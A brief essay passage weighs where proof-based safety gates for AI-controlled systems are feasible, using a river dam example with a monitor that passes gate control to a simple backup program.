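I think the supporters are right about software and about physical systems that engineers understand well, where a proof-based gate already seems feasible and would catch errors that tests miss. The critics are right about general-purpose assistants, because nobody has proposed a specification that would cover most of what people ask them to do. Systems like the dam fall in between, because the model is good but may be wrong when it matters. The dam's designers could add a monitor that gives a simple backup program control of the gates whenever the river leaves the range the model allows. This protects the town only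 if the monitor detects the problem early enough for the backup program to act.
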